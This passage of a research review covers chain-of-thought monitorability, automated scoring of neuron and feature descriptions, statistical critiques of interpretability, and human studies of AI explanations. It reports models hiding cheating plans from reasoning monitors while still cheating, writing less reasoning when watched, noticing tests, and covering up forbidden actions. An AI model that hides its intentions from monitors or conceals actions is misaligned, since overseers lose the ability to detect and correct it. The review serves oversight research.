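The largest change is in silent reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models the institute had tested was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the jump is large enough to weaken METR's argument, which depends on hard tasks requiring written reasoning. A puzzle like the one about the donkey's pasta may no longer be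 hard enough to require it.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only by telling models to do it, and has no figures on how often they do it in normal use. Models' awareness of tests makes such figures harder to get. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching. A test score may therefore be a poor guide to reasoning that the model expects nobody to read.

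Results are hard to compare partly because "monitorability" has more than one meaning, and a model could do well by one definition and badly by another. Taylor and colleagues call a system monitorable to the extent that an observer can catch it doing something undesirable. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also includes whether the observer can tell if it is working as intended. OpenAI's definition covers any property of interest, including harmless ones.

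### How training can spoil the measure

A developer that dislikes what it reads in a model's reasoning can train the model to write something else. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training when its reasoning showed a plan to cheat on programming tasks.

The model learned to keep such intentions out of its reasoning, and still cheated. Anyone who measured the problem by reading the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement, even though the reasoning had become a less accurate record of what the model did. Detecting this requires a way to identify cheating that doesn't depend on the model's own account. OpenAI now aims to avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning, according to Guan and colleagues.

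Training can also make a model's reasoning more monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested. Each had become less monitorable, in one case because earlier training had taught the model to write very compressed reasoning. But the reward is close to what many of the tests measure. Once a developer trains a model to write reasoning that predicts its answers, a high score for prediction is weaker evidence that the reasoning faithfully describes how the model reached them.

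## How are descriptions of a model's internal parts scored?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer, so some researchers examine its activations instead and describe its internal parts in words. The part is usually a neuron, which produces one number for each token the model reads, or a feature, which is a part that a sparse autoencoder finds. A sparse autoencoder can find tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers use another language model, called the explainer, to write the descriptions.

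Researchers first run the model under study on a large collection of text and record the words on which the part is active. They then give the explainer some passages with those words marked. If the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", the explainer might describe the part as responding to idioms.

### Predicting where a part will be active

A good description should let a reader predict where else the part will be active. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) turned this idea into a test called simulation scoring. Another model, the simulator, reads the description and a text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activity. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together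 perfectly.

Suppose a neuron is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explainer misses the condition and writes "active on the word 'stop'". The simulator then reads "Don't stop now, the bus stop is near".

| | Don't | stop | now | the | bus | stop | is | near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted activity | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

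The correlation is about 0.65, a decent score even though the description is wrong about half the places it identifies. On the text "Don't stop now" alone, the same description would have scored a perfect 1. Leo Gao, a member of the OpenAI team, found a real "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a model older and much smaller than GPT-4. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on how the neuron responded to them. The method worked less well on larger models, and OpenAI suggested this may be because their later layers are harder to explain. A low score is hard to interpret because the description may be bad, the simulator may be bad at using it,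 or the neuron may do something that no short description could capture.

### Cheaper tests

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own.

EleutherAI's main saving came from a test called detection, in which a judge model reads the description and decides which whole passages activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 passages that activate it and 20 random ones that don't. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on the two groups. A judge that picks out 45 of the 50 active passages and rejects 10 of the 20 others gets (90% + 50%) / 2, or 70%. A judge that answers "active" every time would be right on 50 of the 70 passages but would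 score only 50%, the same as guessing.

A related test, fuzzing, marks particular words in a passage, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activated the feature. This should catch a description that fits the general topic but picks out the wrong words.

The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the two tests measure something similar to simulation but not identical. A serious weakness of fuzzing was that the judge could hardly ever recognize the wrongly marked passages, even though EleutherAI had chosen the wrong words at random. Larger and smaller judges also gave different scores to the same descriptions.

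Random passages make detection too easy. If a feature responds to old age but is labelled "chest pain", a judge using that label will still correctly reject a recipe or a football report. Only unusual medical notes would expose the mistake, and a random sample will contain few of them. EleutherAI proposed drawing the counterexamples from passages that activate similar features. It also had a model write new sentences from each description. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the sentences activated the feature.

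Descriptions also depend on which passages the explainer is given. If it is given only the strongest examples, it tends to write a description too narrow to cover the weaker ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo and colleagues, 2024) includes guidelines for descriptions that hold across a broader range of contexts.

### What happens when researchers alter the part

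All of these tests check when a part is active, not how it affects the model's answer. Suppose a researcher finds a part that responds to chest pain, labels it correctly and gets a perfect detection score. She then switches the part off while the model reads the 71-year-old's record. The diagnosis doesn't change, because the model relied on his age. Anyone who took her label as explaining the model's answer would have wrongly expected the diagnosis to change.

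A good description can also score badly. EleutherAI examined a feature in a small Pythia model that was active on an assortment of function words and punctuation marks, with no visible pattern. The feature had a much clearer effect on the output, making "she", "her" and "herself" more likely. "Promotes female pronouns" is a good description of that feature, but a judge can't use it to pick out the passages where the feature is active. EleutherAI concluded that such descriptions need causal tests, in which researchers alter the feature and check whether the output changes as the description implies.

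More recent work takes the model's output into account from the start. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based partly on automated descriptions and partly on what each neuron adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering a model's behavior, they worked about as well as trained methods. Because Shone and Dunlap picked neurons that looked promising for each task, the results don't show how accurate a typical description is. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) adds that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether it will steer behavior.

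### Scoring a whole sparse autoencoder

Researchers who compare sparse autoencoders also score each one as a whole. Besides averaging its description scores, they commonly measure how closely its features, added back together, match the original activations. Some tests check whether the autoencoder has features for particular concepts or facts, or whether researchers can use its features to remove knowledge from a model.

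Another common measure is how much worse the model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. This increase in error is usually compared with the far larger increase caused by replacing the activations with zeros. If zeros raise the model's prediction error by 10 units and the rebuilt activations raise it by 0.2, the tool scores 98% because it avoids 98% of the increase caused by zeros.

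That 98% can still mean a large drop in performance. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Small increases in error matter a lot when a model is already good, because developers spend heavily to remove them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied in the same thread: "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality."

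### Good scores from a network that has learned nothing

A simple check on any of these scores is to apply the same method to a model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so a score meant to detect learned concepts should be low. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

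The researchers randomized the models in three ways. One version used the weights from before training began. Another replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and a third did the same but kept the trained numbers that represent each token. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so that the same word looked different each time. They trained sparse autoencoders on every version, had Llama 3.1 70B describe a sample of 100 features from each, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

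On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Several reconstruction measures were also similar for the trained and randomized versions. On the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower, so the check failed mainly on larger models, which are closer in size to the ones people use.

The descriptions of the random models' features may well have been accurate. A random model still processes the same word in much the same way each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" is then a correct description. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as they would if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, features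 in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. Correctly labeling a single-word feature raises the average score as much as correctly labeling an idea the model has learned, so the average can't show whether a tool has found anything the model learned.

The result doesn't apply to every score or every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which description scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones, and sparse autoencoders found far more structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. They recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones and adding measures of how abstract the features are.

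### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 in every 1,000 will seem to respond by chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for this.

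Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the study of AI models has the same problem in a worse form. They call it a "dead salmon" when a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. Their examples include plausible results that researchers have obtained from random networks using sparse autoencoders, highlight explanations, probes (simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations) and methods for finding circuits (small sets of connected parts that are supposed to carry out some behavior).

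Their own demonstration used BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomized. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for signs of whether each review was positive. Many correlations passed the 5% threshold, and a probe did better than chance. The standard correction would probably remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe would still do better than chance, because "superb" and "awful" are different words in the input and some of that difference remains after processing with random weights.

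A correction for chance is therefore only part of the answer. Méloux and colleagues separate four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- The result may depend on the sample of text, the random starting point or the number of things tested.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit the model badly.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The measurement may not match the claim, as when a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations and concludes that the model uses it.

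They regard the several equally good explanations as the deepest problem, because neither more data nor a stricter threshold will remove it.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

A circuit usually gets a good score if the model still behaves the same after researchers disable everything outside it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how this goes wrong, which is easy to adapt to the 71-year-old. Suppose two parts of the model, A and B, each switch on when a patient is old, and the model answers "probably" if either is on. Either part can then produce every answer correctly with the other disabled, so "A makes the diagnosis", "B makes the diagnosis" and "A and B both contribute" all get perfect scores. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple.

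In a different experiment, the researcher switches A on for a young patient, and the model answers "probably". If only B mattered, it would have answered "unlikely". Switching B on rules out the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the explanation that mentions both.

Large models often contain backup routes of this kind. Researchers have disabled parts that seemed important and found that other parts made up for the loss. The researcher in the example knew which two switches to try, but the backup routes in a real model may operate only in certain contexts. Finding experiments that separate them is an unsolved problem.

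An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025), searched for such ties in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Several circuits reproduced a network's behavior with no error, and a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation.

The paper also used a more demanding test, interchange intervention. Researchers copy a part's activity from the model's run on one input into its run on another, and count how often the answer changes as the explanation predicts. This kind of experiment separated A from B. But several different algorithms got perfect scores for the same network, and a single algorithm could match several different places in the network. A perfect score therefore shows that an explanation is consistent with the experiments, but a rival explanation might score just as well.

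### Testing against alternatives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They would then report the remaining error, how much the result varies, and every explanation that fits equally well, not just the one their method returned.

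They would also compare the result with explicit alternatives, such as random networks. The test repeats the whole analysis on many randomized copies of the model and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If a researcher tries 20 random copies and none matches the real model's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If 7 out of 100 match it, p is 8/101, or about 0.079, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Other comparisons randomize only one block of the model, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version. Each rules out a different alternative, and several need little extra computing.

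Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probes, with 100 random copies each. A probe for sentiment in film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained BERT model, but its results on each layer were statistically indistinguishable from its results on the random copies. A probe for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

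The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The numbers representing the tokens explained about 45% of the variation in location before any further computation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's later layers did clearly better than the random ones. The model had therefore learned something about geography, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

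Failing such a test doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. As the paper points out, much of what a probe reads is already in the input, and the comparison with a random network measures only what the model's own computation adds. Passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is right either, because the comparison rules out only one kind of rival explanation. In the example with two switches, "A makes the diagnosis" would easily beat a random model and still be wrong. Méloux and colleagues call correcting for dead salmons a low bar.

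Some researchers think better methods will solve these problems without a statistical overhaul. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one at a time. Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 neuron descriptions at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about the networks themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that much of the apparent tangle in early networks came from fixable design flaws. Even if he is right, a clear label for every neuron wouldn't by itself show which neurons produced a particular answer.

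### Translating activity into text

A label for a part stays the same whatever the model is reading, while newer tools describe the model's activity at one particular moment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of Anthropic's tool, in which one copy of a model learns to put activations into words and another learns to rebuild the activations from those words.

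Good reconstruction means the text carries information about the activations, but a person could still misread it. The two copies train together, so they could in principle settle on wording that the second copy interprets differently from a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable, so they checked the descriptions in other ways.

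The researchers tested whether the descriptions revealed things that a reader could infer from the conversation, such as a user's gender or occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models they tried. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, though it hadn't written so. The researchers sought support for this from other interpretability techniques and from changes to the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents without it.

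Editing a description provides a causal check. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an independent commentary, reports that Anthropic's researchers edited some descriptions, used the edited versions to intervene on the model, and saw its output change. This is better evidence than reconstruction alone, but only for the examples they tried. The commentary also notes that a description's content depends on the layer it comes from, and recommends confirming even a repeated theme by other means before reporting it as a finding. It raises a concern also familiar from chains of thought, that if developers reward a model for activations that produce harmless descriptions, the descriptions may stop being useful for audits.

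Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), lists words instead of writing sentences. It estimates how activity in a middle layer affects what the model is likely to produce later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use it to find concepts that the model is ready to put into words, and they check the results by altering those concepts inside the model. They also describe a much larger volume of automatic processing that the lens doesn't cover and the model can't report.

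In some cases, researchers know what a lens should find. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model would normally have to work out "France" before "Paris", so a good lens should show "France" in the middle layers even if the model never writes it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use hidden intermediate steps like this to test the J++ lens, an improved version which discards groups of activations that give noisy readings. It revealed the steps more reliably than the original lens, although they present this as an early result. Such questions nearly provide a correct answer to score a lens against, but a model can sometimes skip the expected step or reach its answer by another route.

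### Away from complete explanations

Two leading groups no longer aim mainly for a full account of how a model works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's team described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress by experiment. This makes success easier to define, but the experiments still need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no random comparison and no estimate of uncertainty.

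Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model had been difficult to produce, but translating its internal activity into text was proving workable.

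Lindsey's other reasons come from the models' recent behavior. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses activity-to-text tools as the basis for monitors on models in public use, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

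## Do explanations help the people who read them?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help the person who reads it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test of explanations for fact-checking. An AI system checked the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy that went into building it, and answered "false" with 31% certainty. One kind of explanation listed the phrases in the source documents that had raised or lowered the system's certainty. For instance, the words "expended to" matched "invested in building" in the claim, which made the system less certain. The researchers expected explanations of this kind to help people decide when to rely on the system, but some participants found them hard to follow.

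Researchers can ask readers whether an explanation is clear, satisfying or trustworthy, or they can measure whether it helps readers predict the model's answers, catch its errors or make better decisions.

Ratings are easy to collect, but people give fairly high ratings even to explanations that give no reasons. In Warren and colleagues' control group, the explanation only repeated the system's verdict and how certain it was. Participants rated its usefulness at 4.70 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.12 for an explanation that gave reasons. They also reported using it in about a third of their decisions.

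Readers' trust and confidence are also poor guides to whether an explanation helps them. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading explanations but hardly any better at predicting the model. *What large language models know and what people think they know* describes experiments in which longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study of fact-checking with 68 people, both correct reasoning and cues about how certain the model was raised readers' trust. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, a study with 589 participants, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

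### How a typical experiment works

In these experiments, participants get a set of problems and an AI system's answer to each. One group sees only the answers, while another also sees explanations. Some experiments add a group that works without AI. The researchers know the right answers and make sure the AI gets some of the problems wrong. They then record how often participants are right, how confident they feel and how often they accept the AI's wrong answers (over-reliance).

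A study of whether explanations help people needs a comparison group that sees only the AI's answers, because an explanation usually reveals the answer too. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that explanations from language models raised 20 volunteers' accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25% on 12 questions about trustworthiness. Unless people in the comparison condition also saw the model's answers, the answers alone could account for the gains.

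Accuracy also needs splitting up, because people can be right by following good advice or by rejecting bad advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, therefore report two other measures. Agreement is how often participants chose the AI's answer when it was right. Error recovery is how often they chose the right answer when the AI was wrong. In their main experiments, the AI was right on six problems out of ten, so

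accuracy = 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × error recovery

If an AI is right 60% of the time, someone who accepts all its answers agrees with it 100% of the time, corrects none of its errors and is 60% accurate. An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept the AI's answers can therefore raise their accuracy, as long as the AI is right more often than they are.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

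Cohen and colleagues first tried to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it comes with. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Students answered each puzzle alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's choice and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a specialised image model, showing which parts of the picture had most affected that model's answer.

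When the students saw the AI's choice, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed, going from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

The rise in confidence was small, and some of it may have come from seeing the same puzzle a third time. AI advice can also make people overconfident when it comes without an explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Those with access to the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, but nearly twice as confident.

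In their second study, Cohen and colleagues split 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. Students without AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. In the most widely quoted result, students who read a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer.

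The paper was originally titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and argued that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence in AI and their reliance on it. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the team posted a revision on 18 August with a new title and without the word "persuasion". Both percentages are still in the paper, but in the revised analysis the differences in error recovery across the four groups with AI were not statistically significant (p = .055, just above the usual 5% threshold).

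Missing the significance threshold so narrowly doesn't show that the kinds of help were equally good. Each group saw only 80 wrong answers in total, so the two percentages represent about 13 and 30 recoveries, and the team had not calculated in advance how many participants it would need. The design is a more serious problem than the p-value, because the written explanations came with Claude's answers and the probabilities came with the image model's, so the two groups may have faced different mistakes. The probabilities also pointed students to a second-best option if they doubted the first. The experiment therefore can't show that a probability works better than an explanation of the same answer.

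Neither group did much better than the 60% it would have scored by accepting every answer. By the formula, the students with written explanations were right 57.0% of the time, and those with probabilities 60.5%.

The third study had a very different result. Eighty students used ChatGPT-5 to help them answer ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group read explanations written by human experts.

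| Help with the LSAT questions | Agreement when the AI was right | Error recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI, although they still missed more than half of its errors. Their accuracy was statistically significantly higher than that of each other group. The evidence that they corrected more errors is less certain, because the paper reports identical test statistics for error correction and accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake.

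The contrast may be due to the fact that LSAT questions and their explanations are both text. A student who reads that an argument confuses a cause with a coincidence can reread the argument and check. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the student then has to match to the picture. But the two studies also used different models, and the probabilities were less informative for the LSAT, where ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences mattered.

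### Explanations next to the evidence

Warren and colleagues tested what happens when readers can check an explanation without leaving the page. They recruited 208 people online and showed each person eight claims, with verdicts from a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Half of the verdicts were wrong. All participants could open the two documents the model had used before choosing whether to use its verdict or do more research.

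| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people relied on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't affect their confidence or trust. People still rated the real explanations as more helpful than the control text. They also opened fewer documents when they had an explanation, which may have saved them some reading. That would be a benefit if their decisions stayed as good, and the experiment found no sign that they got worse.

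Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is important to how people judge an AI's output. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

Choosing "do more research" also doesn't necessarily mean that a participant caught an error. A very cautious person could reject every wrong verdict by rejecting all verdicts, and participants did reject about a quarter of the correct ones.

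Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people clicked on links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. The documents were one click away in the same window, and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. The documents' sources were hidden, so some participants looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics, and an unreliable document full of numbers could have misled them.

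### When checking is cheap

Studies of people working with older AI systems had already given mixed results. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, without improving how well person and machine performed together. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a reason why explanations help in only some studies. In five studies, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI, and over-reliance depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation that doesn't make checking easier will do little to reduce over-reliance.

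This account fits the LSAT result and some other recent findings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined people answering questions with AI helpers. Explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the AI's by 12%. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

Explanations did less well in a study of people screening real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a language model's recommendations improved the screeners' decisions, but adding written explanations made screeners more likely to follow the recommendations without improving their decisions. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* adds that screeners deferred to wrong recommendations more often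 when the model explained itself. Screeners can't quickly check a prediction that a project will succeed, which may be why persuasive explanations did more harm here than in the LSAT study.

Many people don't check advice even when checking is easy. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a conversational style made a chatbot's false health advice more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that a tool for checking the advice made users more sceptical. But only about half of the people used the tool, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026), which gives the number of participants as 477.

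Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, similarly found that some users always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did. A warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers. These two studies tested a chatbot's manner, not its explanations, but a chatbot explains its own answers in the same friendly prose. Making an explanation easy to check may therefore not protect the least suspicious readers.

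### A developer, a doctor and a rejected applicant

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, list purposes that explanations serve, including meeting legal requirements, making scientific discoveries, winning customers' trust and finding faults. They conclude that the value of an explanation depends on its audience.

The developer of the model that diagnosed heart disease from a patient's age might want to know whether it relies too heavily on age across thousands of patients. A table of highlight scores or a list of sparse autoencoder features could be a good explanation for her, even though few patients could understand it. A suitable test of such an explanation would be to count how many faults developers find with it in the model.

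A doctor with a few minutes for one patient needs to know whether this diagnosis is likely to be wrong, preferably from something he can check in the patient's record. An explanation such as "The model gave most weight to the patient's age, and his blood pressure and cholesterol are normal" would help him more than a table covering thousands of other people. Error recovery is a reasonable measure of explanations meant for doctors, provided that the study's participants are doctors.

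Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because the applicant has moved house three times in two years. She wants to know whether the bank has its facts right, what she could change and whether she has grounds for a complaint. Atakishiyev and colleagues trace the legal idea of a "right to explanation" to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and describe its main point as a duty to justify specific decisions. Error recovery doesn't apply here, because the applicant isn't deciding whether to accept the model's answer. A test for applicants might instead measure how many mistakes they find in their own records, or how many get a loan after following the advice the explanation implies.

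The sentence about moving house could therefore do very well in the applicant's test and badly in the developer's, since it reveals little about how the model treats anyone else. Averaging the two results would hide this difference. Sun similarly concludes that no single type of explanation or metric is enough, given the range of explanation types and tasks.

Readers in the same role also differ. In the first puzzle study, when a student's answer differed from the AI's, students who were least confident in their answer adopted the AI's 81.8% of the time, while the most confident did so 35.9% of the time. Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more (correlation 0.26) and the documents less (−0.29). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the readers who most need to check an explanation are somewhat less likely to do so.

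Most experiments don't recruit the people the explanations are meant for. Cohen and colleagues' participants were university students with backgrounds in science and technology, and Warren and colleagues' were native English speakers from an online recruitment site. A cardiologist may notice the weakness in a medical argument that a student would accept, or may be too busy to read the argument.

### What a study costs and how long it lasts

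Warren and colleagues paid 208 participants £4.50 each for about half an hour's work. The total was £936 for about 104 hours, before any fees to the recruitment site. They had calculated that they needed 207 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

The preparation took more skilled labour. The team tried out the experiment in hour-long sessions with five people, who often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict, instead of whether each claim was true, and limited them to five minutes per claim. They also checked every explanation, edited some by hand and replaced claims that were too vague or too familiar. Afterwards, two of the researchers separately read and sorted all the written comments.

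A company that trains language models can afford to pay lay volunteers. Mayne and colleagues compared 18 models using automated predictors. Doing the same with 70 people for each model would take 1,260 people and cost about £5,700 at the same rate. Doctors are far harder to recruit, and their time costs much more. Researchers also have to repeat the work for each new task and each new kind of reader.

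The results can go out of date quickly too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more than a year old when Cohen and colleagues first posted their paper in April 2026. It solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the first study, and for some puzzles the researchers had to tell it how many shapes were in the picture. A newer model might explain its right answers more clearly and its wrong ones more convincingly, so error recovery could improve or worsen. Cohen and colleagues expect that the best kind of help may change as models improve.

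Error-catching becomes harder to study as models improve, because participants have fewer mistakes to catch. Researchers can avoid this by choosing questions that the model gets wrong, as Cohen and colleagues did. But people who see an AI fail four times in ten have more reason to be suspicious of it than people who use a reliable one every day, so such an experiment may overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary use.

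## Can a language model grade explanations in place of people?

Researchers who can't recruit hundreds of volunteers often have a language model, called an LLM judge, rate the explanations instead. The judge's prompt contains the explanation, a list of qualities to grade (the rubric) and a scale, and the judge outputs a number for each quality.

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade explanations. One prompt tells the model to answer as an end user with no technical background. It then presents a prediction that a telecom customer will stay with the company, and an explanation that lists changes that would have reversed the prediction, such as total charges of 8,285 instead of 221. The model has to grade the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight questions, such as "How clearly is the explanation presented?", and justify each grade in one sentence.

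The researchers collected 17,252 sets of grades this way. They also paid 48 people £6.50 each to grade six explanations, or just over £1 per explanation. At that rate, 17,252 sets of grades from people would have cost about £18,700 and taken roughly 1,200 hours.

XAI-Arena uses explanations of programs that make predictions from tables of data. The other main studies of LLM judges also used explanations of models much simpler than a chatbot, so this evidence applies only indirectly to explanations of a language model's answers.

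### Eight grades for each explanation

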